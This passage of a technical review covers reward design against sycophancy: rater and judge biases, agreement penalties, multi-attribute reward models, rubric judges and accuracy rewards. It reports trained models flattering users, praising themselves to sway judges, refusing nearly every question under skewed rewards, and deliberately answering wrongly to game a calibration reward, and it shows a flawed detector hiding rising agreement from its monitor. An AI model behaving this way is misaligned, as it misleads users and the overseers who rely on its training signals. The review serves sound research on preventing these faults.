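More recent work suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weak on average and depends heavily on who is rating. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the preferred and rejected replies were in three public datasets. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on replies from competing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators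 in five countries to study differences in values.

Much of this preference was harmless, because the margins were often largest when the user was right. When users made invalid moral claims, the margin was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, but 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to a product's approval signal, since its voters judge replies to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that judging replies to one's own prompts produces more sycophantic rewards than independent rating does. The Chatbot Arena figure is consistent with this, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

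### What users prefer when the advice is about them

People show a clearer preference when they judge advice about their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) began by measuring how readily 11 chatbots approve of what users have done. One of its three datasets was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all chosen because the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The chatbots sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

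They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or neutral, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the effect of sycophancy, in points on a seven-point scale.

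| Measure | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the replies that made them surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. Neither the tone of the replies nor their supposed author changed the effect on participants' judgement of the dispute. A reward fitted to these ratings would have a positive gap. The live chat suggests that participants still prefer such replies when the conflict is real.

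Nobody knew who had been right in the real conflicts, so some of the agreement may have been deserved. The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and left out neutral replies, because people often read them as approval. The results therefore don't show how users would rate a tactful reply that supports the person but questions what they did.

### Automated judges can favour agreement too

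The gap still needs to be measured when a language model replaces human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write rubrics (lists of criteria for a judge) for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers used each rubric to train a small Llama model with GRPO, and trained another copy with a rubric for the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, models trained for the 20 qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained for the opposite qualities. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked qualities that seemed likely to produce it. When they picked qualities at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others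 reduced it.

A reward may favour sycophancy even when it is based on explicit instructions against it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward that is a weighted sum of rubric scores. The weights were fitted to a language model's preferences under Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, which discourages sycophancy. The weight on sycophancy was still positive. With this kind of reward, the designer can see the fault and forbid a positive weight, which isn't possible with an ordinary reward model that outputs a single number.

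### Penalising agreement

A designer who finds a reward gap can add new criteria such as accuracy, or keep the existing reward and subtract a penalty when a reply agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues worked out how large the penalty must be to stop training from increasing agreement. For a single prompt it is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{s}\,\ln\frac{\bar{w}_{\text{agree}}}{\bar{w}_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

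where $\bar{w}_{\text{agree}}$ and $\bar{w}_{\text{correct}}$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies. In the invented example, this is half of ln(7.39 / 2.72), or 0.5. If correcting replies already have the higher average weight, the penalty is zero.

Shapira and colleagues also proved that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to what training would have produced without it. The penalty shifts probability from agreeing replies to correcting ones without changing the relative probabilities within each group, so the model keeps anything useful the reward teaches about clarity or tone. Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they suggest a single shared penalty, which stops agreement from rising on average but not on every prompt.

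The guarantee is modest, because a model that endorsed false beliefs 30% of the time before training may still do so at the same rate afterwards. A larger penalty can reduce this agreement further. In the invented example, a penalty of 1.0 brings it down to about 14%.

The penalty resembles an accuracy score because only reward differences matter, so taking 0.5 from every agreeing reply has the same effect as giving 0.5 to all the others. But the penalty treats a true correction the same as a reply that replaces the user's false claim with another falsehood. An accuracy score distinguishes the two, and it also works when the user has expressed no belief. The case for the penalty is that it fixes one known fault without changing the rest of the reward.

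A penalty for agreeing with users should not apply when the user is right, so it requires a way to recognise false beliefs, which is much of the work of scoring accuracy. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be subtle. For example, a reply may mention only the evidence for a claim without endorsing it.

Training makes the detector's mistakes more harmful. Suppose that in the invented example the detector misses half of the agreeing replies. With a penalty of 0.5, agreement then rises from 30% to 44% of replies, and the undetected share of that agreement grows from half to nearly three-quarters. A designer who monitored training with the same detector would see only the agreement it detects, which falls from 15% of replies to 12%.

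Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. Papadatos and Freedman had tried a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), detecting sycophancy with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations. Their penalty reduced sycophancy, but they used best-of-N sampling, in which the model that writes the replies never adapts to the probe. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score but did not publish a comparison that would isolate the score's effect.

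### When sycophancy appears in training

The covariance identity gives the change in sycophancy from reward training, which may be only part of a model's total sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that the model that became Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and that some forms of sycophancy increased during it.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 saved versions of models from five open families, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The versions ranged from the pretrained base model, through fine-tuning on sample answers and DPO, to the released chatbot. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions and used the probability the model gave each option to measure its own answer's lead over a wrong one, and how much of that lead disappeared when somebody in the prompt endorsed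 the wrong answer.

This avoids a problem with the usual measure, which counts how often a model changes its answer. If a suggestion reduces the lead by 2 in log-odds, a model that started with a lead of 1 switches and a model that started with a lead of 3 does not, although the suggestion moved both equally. Later training stages made the lead two to twenty times as large, depending on the model family and question set, so released models can switch less often than base models while giving the user's opinion just as much weight.

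Yao and colleagues found that two kinds of sycophancy arise at different stages. Deference to a claim in the prompt was already present in every base model. Base models moved further toward a professor's claim than toward one from a stranger who is almost always wrong, and later training mostly preserved such rankings. Merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing it, so part of the movement is not deference.

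Models mostly began giving up correct answers when the user objected only after pretraining. When the user only expressed doubt and asked whether the model was sure, base models largely kept their answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. The behaviour was already present after fine-tuning on sample answers, before any preference training. Preference training with DPO then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in OLMo 2, so preference training can change the behaviour in either direction, as the covariance identity implies.

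Objections that named another answer were more effective. Released and partly trained chatbots followed a user's wrong suggestion on 12 to 52% of questions when the user included it with the question, and on 61 to 100% when the user made it after the chatbot had answered. These were small models that answered with a single letter and did not reason first, so current chatbots may behave differently.

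A designer should therefore measure the starting model's agreement as well as the reward gap, and check the sample conversations used for fine-tuning for replies that give in too easily. A strong KL penalty may otherwise preserve the fault, because it keeps the policy close to a model that already gives in. The test should also cover users who are right to object, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes between right answers changed to wrong ones and wrong answers changed to right ones.

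Some sycophancy appears only when people use the finished model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before the question, as a chatbot with memory might, and inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested. The rise averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. If a product keeps such profiles, its designer should include them in the prompts used to measure the reward gap.

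## Getting separate scores from raters, reward models and rubrics

A designer who wants training to reward accuracy, creativity and consistency needs a separate score for each. People can rate every attribute of a reply, and a reward model can learn to predict their ratings. The designer can also train a separate model for each principle, or have a language model score replies against a rubric. These methods work for almost any criterion, but human raters and language-model judges tend to give a reply they favor overall higher scores on everything, so several of the scores can end up measuring little more than approval.

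### Predicting ratings of each attribute

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia collected attribute ratings. At least three annotators rated each reply from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Agreement on helpfulness was low at first, at 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It reached 0.79 after Nvidia clarified its guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and dropped the most disputed replies. Some of that rise came from dropping disputed replies, which raises agreement without improving anyone's judgement. Nvidia excluded about half of the annotations and kept 21,362 rated replies.

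The team then gave a language model five numerical outputs and trained it to minimise the squared difference between those outputs and the ratings. A correctness score of 3 is supposed to mean the same thing on every prompt, whereas Bradley-Terry scores can only be compared between replies to the same prompt. Rating-based scores therefore suit a rule such as ignoring approval when correctness is below 3.

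*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) instead trained a separate preference model for each of about a dozen principles, including factuality, empathy and sycophancy. Each model learned from GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons of pairs of replies on its principle. The models were small add-ons to a shared network and worked as well as full-sized models.

Williams then fitted weights for the principles to human preferences in Anthropic's data. Only the sycophancy model, which gave higher scores to less sycophantic replies, got a negative weight, so raters tended to prefer the more sycophantic reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found the same tendency in that data using another method. With separate models, a designer can set this weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new feedback. The reward then predicts the raters' choices slightly less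 well, as intended if raters chose some replies because they were flattering.

The methods differ most in how much work it takes to add a criterion. With attribute ratings, people have to rate thousands of replies again. A separate reward model needs new comparisons and another round of training. A rubric needs only another line of text, but the judge has to score every reply the policy writes during training.

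### ArmoRM

Attribute scores still have to be combined into one number, and the right weights may depend on the prompt. Safety matters more for a question about explosives than for an arithmetic problem. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, a reward model that sets the weights separately for each prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula, then fitted a layer on top to predict 19 attributes drawn from eight datasets.

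Most of the attribute scores turned out to rise with length. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. Suppose each extra point of verbosity goes with an average of 0.4 extra points of helpfulness, so $\lambda$ is 0.4. A long reply with helpfulness 3.5 and verbosity 3 then drops to 2.3, while a short one with helpfulness 3.2 and verbosity 1 drops only to 2.8 and now scores higher. The correction also penalizes some long replies that earned their higher marks by being more complete.

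Finally, a small network called a gate reads the prompt and gives each attribute a weight $g_i(x)$. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. The reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y)$$

The researchers trained the gate on pairs of replies, again with the Bradley-Terry formula. The gate sees only the prompt, so the policy can't shift the weights by changing how it writes its reply.

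ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model gives the better of two replies the higher score. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size scored 83.6, and Nvidia's five-output model, with more than 40 times as many parameters, scored 89.3. ArmoRM's largest gains over the Bradley-Terry model were on reasoning and difficult chat, but it was slightly less accurate on easy chat. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the ratings, the length correction and the gate.

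The gate is the main concern for a designer worried about approval because it learns its weights from preferences. If raters reward agreement, it can shift weight towards attributes on which agreeable replies score well. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) replaces the gate with a plain average of five rubric dimensions, so each contributes one fifth of its score to the reward. This is less flexible but much easier to check.

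### Training on preferences and ratings together

Good attribute ratings are scarce, while simple preferences are plentiful. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, found that a model can learn from both at once. Their network has one output $s$ for overall preference and a set of outputs $a$ for attributes. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

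$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(y_c)-s(y_r))}} \;+\; \lVert a(y) - \text{ratings}(y) \rVert^2$$

The left-hand term uses pairs in which a rater chose $y_c$ over $y_r$, and the right-hand term uses rated replies. The pairs and the rated replies can come from different datasets.

The table gives RewardBench scores for models trained on 40,000 pairs, on Nvidia's roughly 20,000 rated replies, or on both. The researchers averaged the attribute outputs.

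| Model and output | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, attribute outputs | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| Gemma 2B, attribute outputs | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, preference output | 64.2 | 71.0 |

Each kind of training helped the other. For Mistral, most of the gain came from chat and from safety, where accuracy rose from 54.3 to 83.6. None of Nvidia's five attributes measures safety, so the model probably learned it from the preference pairs.

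The researchers also trained small policies against these reward models and scored the results with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of human judgement. In a test on familiar kinds of prompts, training against an ordinary preference model raised the separate model's score at first and then lowered it, while the training reward kept rising. With the jointly trained model, the separate model's score rose throughout. This is good evidence that joint training reduces reward hacking, but not that it reduces flattery, because the separate model had also learned from human preferences.

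The RewardBench figures show that the average of the attribute outputs predicts overall preference better, but they don't show that the correctness output measures correctness better. Joint training might even make the attribute outputs more alike, because preferences now shape the network they share. A designer who wants an accuracy score independent of approval should test the correctness output against correctness ratings it wasn't trained on.

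### Writing and marking a rubric

A rubric breaks the judgement into small questions. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, had people write a rubric for each training prompt. Each criterion had to be objective, check only one thing and make sense without outside information. Together, the criteria had to cover everything important without overlapping. Everyday prompts had about 10 criteria on average, and science and mathematics prompts had 18.

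Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is negative for faults. A language model marks it as met ($g_k = 1$) or not met ($g_k = 0$), and the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

If two criteria have weights of 9 and 4 and a fault has a weight of −3, a reply that meets only the first criterion and commits the fault scores (9 − 3) / (9 + 4), or about 0.46.

Judges make mistakes even on yes-or-no questions. The researchers compared several judges with human markers on replies to 1,000 prompts. The judges' average score was 0.81 on everyday prompts and 0.77 on expert ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They chose GPT-4.1-mini as a compromise between accuracy and cost.

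Judges also differ in how harshly they mark. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian exam essays on a 1,000-point scale. Their average marks differed by up to 219 points, although they ranked the essays about equally well. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points. In GRPO, a constant difference in harshness cancels out because the algorithm subtracts the group's average. But it matters when a reward depends on passing a threshold, or when a designer compares scores from different months. Sunkavalli advises keeping the judge's version fixed and regularly re-marking the same set of essays. Averaging repeated marks makes a score more stable but doesn't remove the judge's bias.

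### Updating a rubric during training

A rubric written before training can't anticipate every trick the policy will learn. Rezaei and colleagues mention policies that praise themselves, for example by announcing that the following advice is the most relevant, which often persuades the judge that it is. They therefore add criteria as training proceeds:

1. The current policy writes eight replies to a prompt, and an earlier version of it writes eight more.
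2. A language model compares the replies in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns these differences into new criteria with weights, then removes duplicates. About eight remain.
4. The judge marks the replies on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

Many of the new criteria concerned evidence, practicality and attempts to game the rubric, such as listing far more items than the user needs.

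The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several rewards. They trained the models in the last column on expert prompts and the others on everyday prompts. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to a reference model's, and GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | GPQA Diamond correct |
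|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 34.7% |
| One overall mark from a judge | 42.2% | 26.9% | 34.5% |
| Fixed human rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 36.2% |
| Human rubrics with added criteria | 55.0% | 30.4% | 38.1% |

Adding criteria gave the best result on every measure in the table, but most of the improvement on AlpacaEval disappears after adjusting for length. Fixed rubrics raised the win rate by 16 points before the adjustment and not at all after it, so the policy probably learned mainly to write longer replies. Adding criteria then raised the adjusted win rate by 2.4 points, which is a modest but more convincing improvement. The gain on GPQA Diamond is about four of its 198 questions.

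Comparing pairs seems to be important. When the language model proposed new criteria from single replies, the unadjusted win rate reached only 48.1%.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, the error in each training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. Adding criteria helps only if they are right. In one of their examples, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. They suggest that the rubric misses a desirable claim, that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that claim would reward an error. Someone should therefore read a sample of the added criteria, especially any that favour agreeing with the user.

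### When several scores carry one signal

The halo effect, a term that goes back to Edward Thorndike in 1920, is the tendency to let an overall impression affect the scores for separate attributes. In a reward with several criteria, it multiplies the influence of approval, because approval also affects the scores for the other criteria.

In the hiking leaflet example, a stiff reply corrects the myth about lightning and a cheerful one repeats it. Suppose the correction deserves 2 points more for accuracy and the replies are otherwise equal, but the judge likes the cheerful one and adds 0.8 to each of its scores. The correction still leads by 1.2 points on accuracy alone. Adding scores for creativity, consistency and approval makes the reward worse here, because the judge's preference then gives the cheerful reply 3.2 extra points across the four scores, and it wins by 1.2.

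Language-model judges' scores on different criteria can overlap very strongly. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), Feuer, Tseng and colleagues had four models compare replies on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so the five scores were almost equivalent to one. The judges' overall verdicts also followed these scores poorly. The scores explained about 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but only 10 to 13% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it didn't reason first. A designer should therefore calculate the total from the separate scores instead of asking the judge for an overall verdict.

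Earlier work found similar patterns. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), scores that GPT-4 gave together had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. A model writes its scores one after another, so each can influence the next. Among people, *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) found signs of a halo effect in crowd workers who rated several criteria at once.

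### Testing whether the scores are distinct

The quickest way to check whether the scores are separate is a correlation table. The designer scores a few hundred replies on every criterion and calculates the correlation between each pair of criteria. It helps to include reply length and predicted approval too. Because training compares replies to the same prompt, it also helps to subtract each prompt's averages before calculating the correlations.

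| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Correctness explains about 89% of the variation in helpfulness, so a reward that adds the two scores counts nearly the same thing twice. Wang, Dong and colleagues think this is because almost all the replies were coherent, so good replies differed from bad ones mainly in factual accuracy. That is plausible, but annotators who liked a reply may also have assumed it was correct.

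A low correlation can also be misleading. Coherence looks fairly distinct, but its ratings contain little signal because the average reply scored 3.6 out of 4 and annotators often disagreed. Similarly, *HelpSteer* (2023) reports that creativity and humour ratings in another dataset, Open Assistant, had correlations below 0.35 with quality, but most of the replies scored low on both. As a rule of thumb, two separate sets of ratings for one criterion should agree with each other more than with the ratings for a different criterion.

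The table doesn't show whether scores rise together because of a halo effect or because the qualities really do go together. Sunkavalli's judges marked five writing skills, and the average correlation between the marks ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. After allowing for the fact that good writers tend to be good at several things, the average correlation was 0.26. Under matched conditions, Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the judges had a stronger halo effect than trained human markers.

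Pairs of replies that differ in only one attribute provide a more direct test. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) has a model rate one attribute of an item, then rate the same attribute again after reading a favourable or unfavourable description of an unrelated one. For a chatbot reward, the designer could take a reply explaining that muscle doesn't turn into fat and add a warm opening without changing any claim. If the warmth score rises by 1.0 and the accuracy score by 0.4, the accuracy score is partly measuring warmth. The designer should also make the reverse change, replacing a true claim with a false one in the same tone. The accuracy score should then fall sharply. The helpfulness score may also fall, but that isn't a halo effect, because false advice is less helpful.

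*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) offers a way to choose which attributes to vary. In its formal model, the attributes that should affect the reward depend on both the question and the reply, while spurious ones depend on the reply alone. Whether a claim answers the question should therefore affect the reward. Length and a cheerful tone are usually spurious, but a cheerful tone should count if the user asks for one.

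### Reducing the overlap

The simplest remedy is to have the judge mark each criterion in a separate call, so that it can't see its earlier marks. When Sunkavalli tried this on six of the cheaper judges, the typical correlation between criteria, after controlling for overall quality, fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls as its standard method for the same reason. Separate calls cost more, since a rubric with 10 criteria needs 10 calls per reply, and they don't remove the whole effect. Feuer and colleagues found that separate marking changed the scores considerably but left the rankings much the same.

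A designer could also adapt ArmoRM's length correction by subtracting a multiple of predicted approval from every other score. This removes the correlation with approval on the reference data, but it also lowers the scores of replies that people like because they are accurate. It is safer to give each judge only the information it needs. For example, the accuracy judge could score a bare list of the reply's claims.

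### Weighting rules by the scatter of their ratings

Some criteria are harder to judge than others. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 10 safety rules, such as avoiding stereotypes. A language model rated about 70,000 pairs of replies on each rule. The researchers measured how spread out each rule's ratings were using entropy, which is zero if every reply gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. They then checked how often the reply people preferred got the higher rating on each rule.

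Rules with more scattered ratings predicted human preferences less well. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 in one dataset and −0.96 in another. Li and colleagues therefore gave each rule a weight that falls as its entropy $H_k$ rises:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

They set $\tau$ to 2, so the weights differ fairly mildly. A rule whose ratings are spread evenly over five marks has an entropy of 1.61. A rule whose ratings are 90% one mark and 10% another has an entropy of 0.33 and gets about twice the weight.

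Entropy weighting, which needs no extra training, reached 88.5% accuracy on RewardBench's safety tasks, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a gate like ArmoRM's. But most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With another starting model, entropy weighting again did best, at 83.1%. However, random weights (80.6%) beat equal ones (77.7%), so differences of a few points may not mean much.

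The method is also harder to justify outside safety. Li and colleagues argue that a high-entropy rule resembles random guessing, and they prove that training would give almost no weight to a rule whose ratings are no higher for better replies. But creativity scores may vary widely because some replies are much more creative than others, while a rule that gives every reply the same mark has zero entropy and can't distinguish good replies from bad ones. Predicting human preferences is also a poor test for a rule against flattery, given the negative weight that Williams found. A designer can tell useful variation from noise by having the judge mark the same replies twice and reducing the weight only of criteria whose marks change.

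## Scoring accuracy

Scoring accuracy against a known answer or a source document makes the score depend less on how much a judge likes the reply overall. This is easy for short answers, but long ones need a checker that works claim by claim, which is slower and makes its own mistakes.

### Questions with a known answer

The simplest accuracy score is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared models trained at large scale with this kind of score, or on reasoning copied from a model trained that way, with counterparts that had neither kind of training. The trained models hallucinated far more on three benchmarks. Li and Ng then examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart trained to reason, got wrong. Most of R1's errors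 came from a false step in its reasoning. The paired models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the reward caused the extra hallucinations.

Li and Ng's remedy is to score the reasoning as well as the answer. A language model compares each sentence of the reasoning with a source text and marks it 1 if the text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The reward is the answer's score plus the average of these marks. A correct answer, which scores 1, receives a reward of 1 + (3 − 1)/4 = 1.5 if three sentences are supported and one is contradicted, and 2 if all four are supported. Li and Ng report that models of 7 and 8 billion parameters hallucinated less and did better at mathematics. The method needs a suitable source text for every question.

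### Admitting ignorance

A score of 1 or 0 also encourages guessing. "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected reward. The usual fix is to give three different rewards: $c$ for a correct answer, $w$ for a wrong one and $a$ for admitting ignorance. If the model's answer has a probability $q$ of being correct, answering pays when $qc + (1-q)w > a$, which means

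$$q > \frac{a - w}{c - w}$$

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, set $c$ to 1 and $w$ to −1 and tried several values of $a$. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions with retrieved documents. Before training, the model answered 48.8% of the test questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
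|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for admitting ignorance from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and reduced correct ones by fewer than 4 points. Wei and colleagues recommend 0 because it gave the highest value of correct minus wrong answers. That measure, like the recommended reward, gives no credit for admitting ignorance. If an admission is worth half a correct answer, the +0.5 reward scores higher, by about 52 to 49. The right setting therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in the product.

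Badly chosen reward values can teach a model to refuse almost every question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reproduced five published methods for making models more factual. One of them, KnowRL, gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal, so answering earns more than refusing on average only if the model is right more than 67% of the time. A model that is right half the time would average 0.5 by answering and 1 by refusing. In four runs, refusals reached 97 to 100% by the last fifth of training. Once every reply in a GRPO group is a refusal, all the advantages are zero, so the reward no longer pushes the model towards answering. A fifth run kept refusals near 0.2% by first fine-tuning the model on sample answers and then using a lower learning rate, so whether a model learns to refuse under this reward also depends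 on the rest of its training.

A model's accuracy can rise even as it gives fewer correct answers, if accuracy is measured only on the questions it attempts. On 500 obscure factual questions, the published KnowRL model had an accuracy of 5.7%, compared with 2.0% for the model it started from. But it refused 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Designers should therefore read accuracy alongside the refusal rate and the number of correct answers.

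Different users may want different thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) puts a target accuracy $p$ in the prompt and sets the penalty for a wrong answer to $p/(1-p)$, which is 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for a target of 90%. In an earlier, unsuccessful attempt, the model behaved the same way whatever the target. The paper traces this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If half the replies in a group are wrong and half admit ignorance, their advantages are −1 and +1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, and these were rare.

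To keep training stable, they removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. A penalty can teach a model to act on its confidence, but that confidence may still be wrong. Accuracy fell furthest below the target on obscure facts, by an average of 38 percentage points on one such test, but it never fell below the target on school mathematics.

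### Stating confidence

A model can also answer and say how sure it is, which is often more useful than silence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after each answer. With $z$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and the same answer given with 50% confidence earns −0.25. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. That maximum is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also increases its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

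One test used questions that require combining several passages, some of which the researchers had removed. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary training on correctness and 0.03 after training with the new reward. Accuracy hardly differed, at 63.0% with ordinary training and 62.1% with the new reward. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the gap was 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward, so the benefit carried over only in part.

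If the confidence term has too much weight, a model can score better by answering wrongly on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried doubling the weight in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The expected reward for an honest answer then becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.12 for its best attempt, but it can get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

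A small Qwen model learned to do this. On the hardest questions in a similar reading test, its accuracy was 9.6%, compared with 21.0% after training on correctness alone. On the easiest questions, it was 53.0%, compared with 62.7%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell almost to zero. At the end of training, such models sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. Accuracy fell little on two other question sets, so a designer who tested only on those would have missed the problem. With the original weight of 1, accuracy stayed close to the level from ordinary training on most sets.

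### Checking a long reply claim by claim

A biography or an explanation has no single correct answer to compare it with. The standard approach is to have a language model split the reply into separate factual claims, search for documents about each claim, and have a model decide whether the documents support it. Precision is the share of claims that the documents support.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned this into a training reward at Meta. Their method has become a common point of comparison, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as one of two representative baselines. If a reply makes $T$ claims, of which $F$ are correct, the reward is

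$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu B$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that a reply with no claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second term rewards detail. In the third, $B$ is 1 if a language model prefers the reply to a reference reply from the starting model and 0 otherwise. A reply in the wrong format gets −1.

Suppose someone asks about a historical figure's life. One reply makes four claims, all correct, and scores 4/5 = 0.80 on the first term. Another makes 50 claims, of which 40 are correct, and scores 40/51, or about 0.78. On precision alone, the shorter reply ranks higher, although the longer one has ten times as many correct facts. A detail weight $\lambda$ of 0.1 adds 0.16 to the shorter reply and 0.37 to the longer one, so the longer reply scores higher, by 1.16 to 0.96. A weight of 0.01 is just enough to put the longer reply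 ahead. However, its ten errors might be tolerable in casual trivia but not in advice about medicines.

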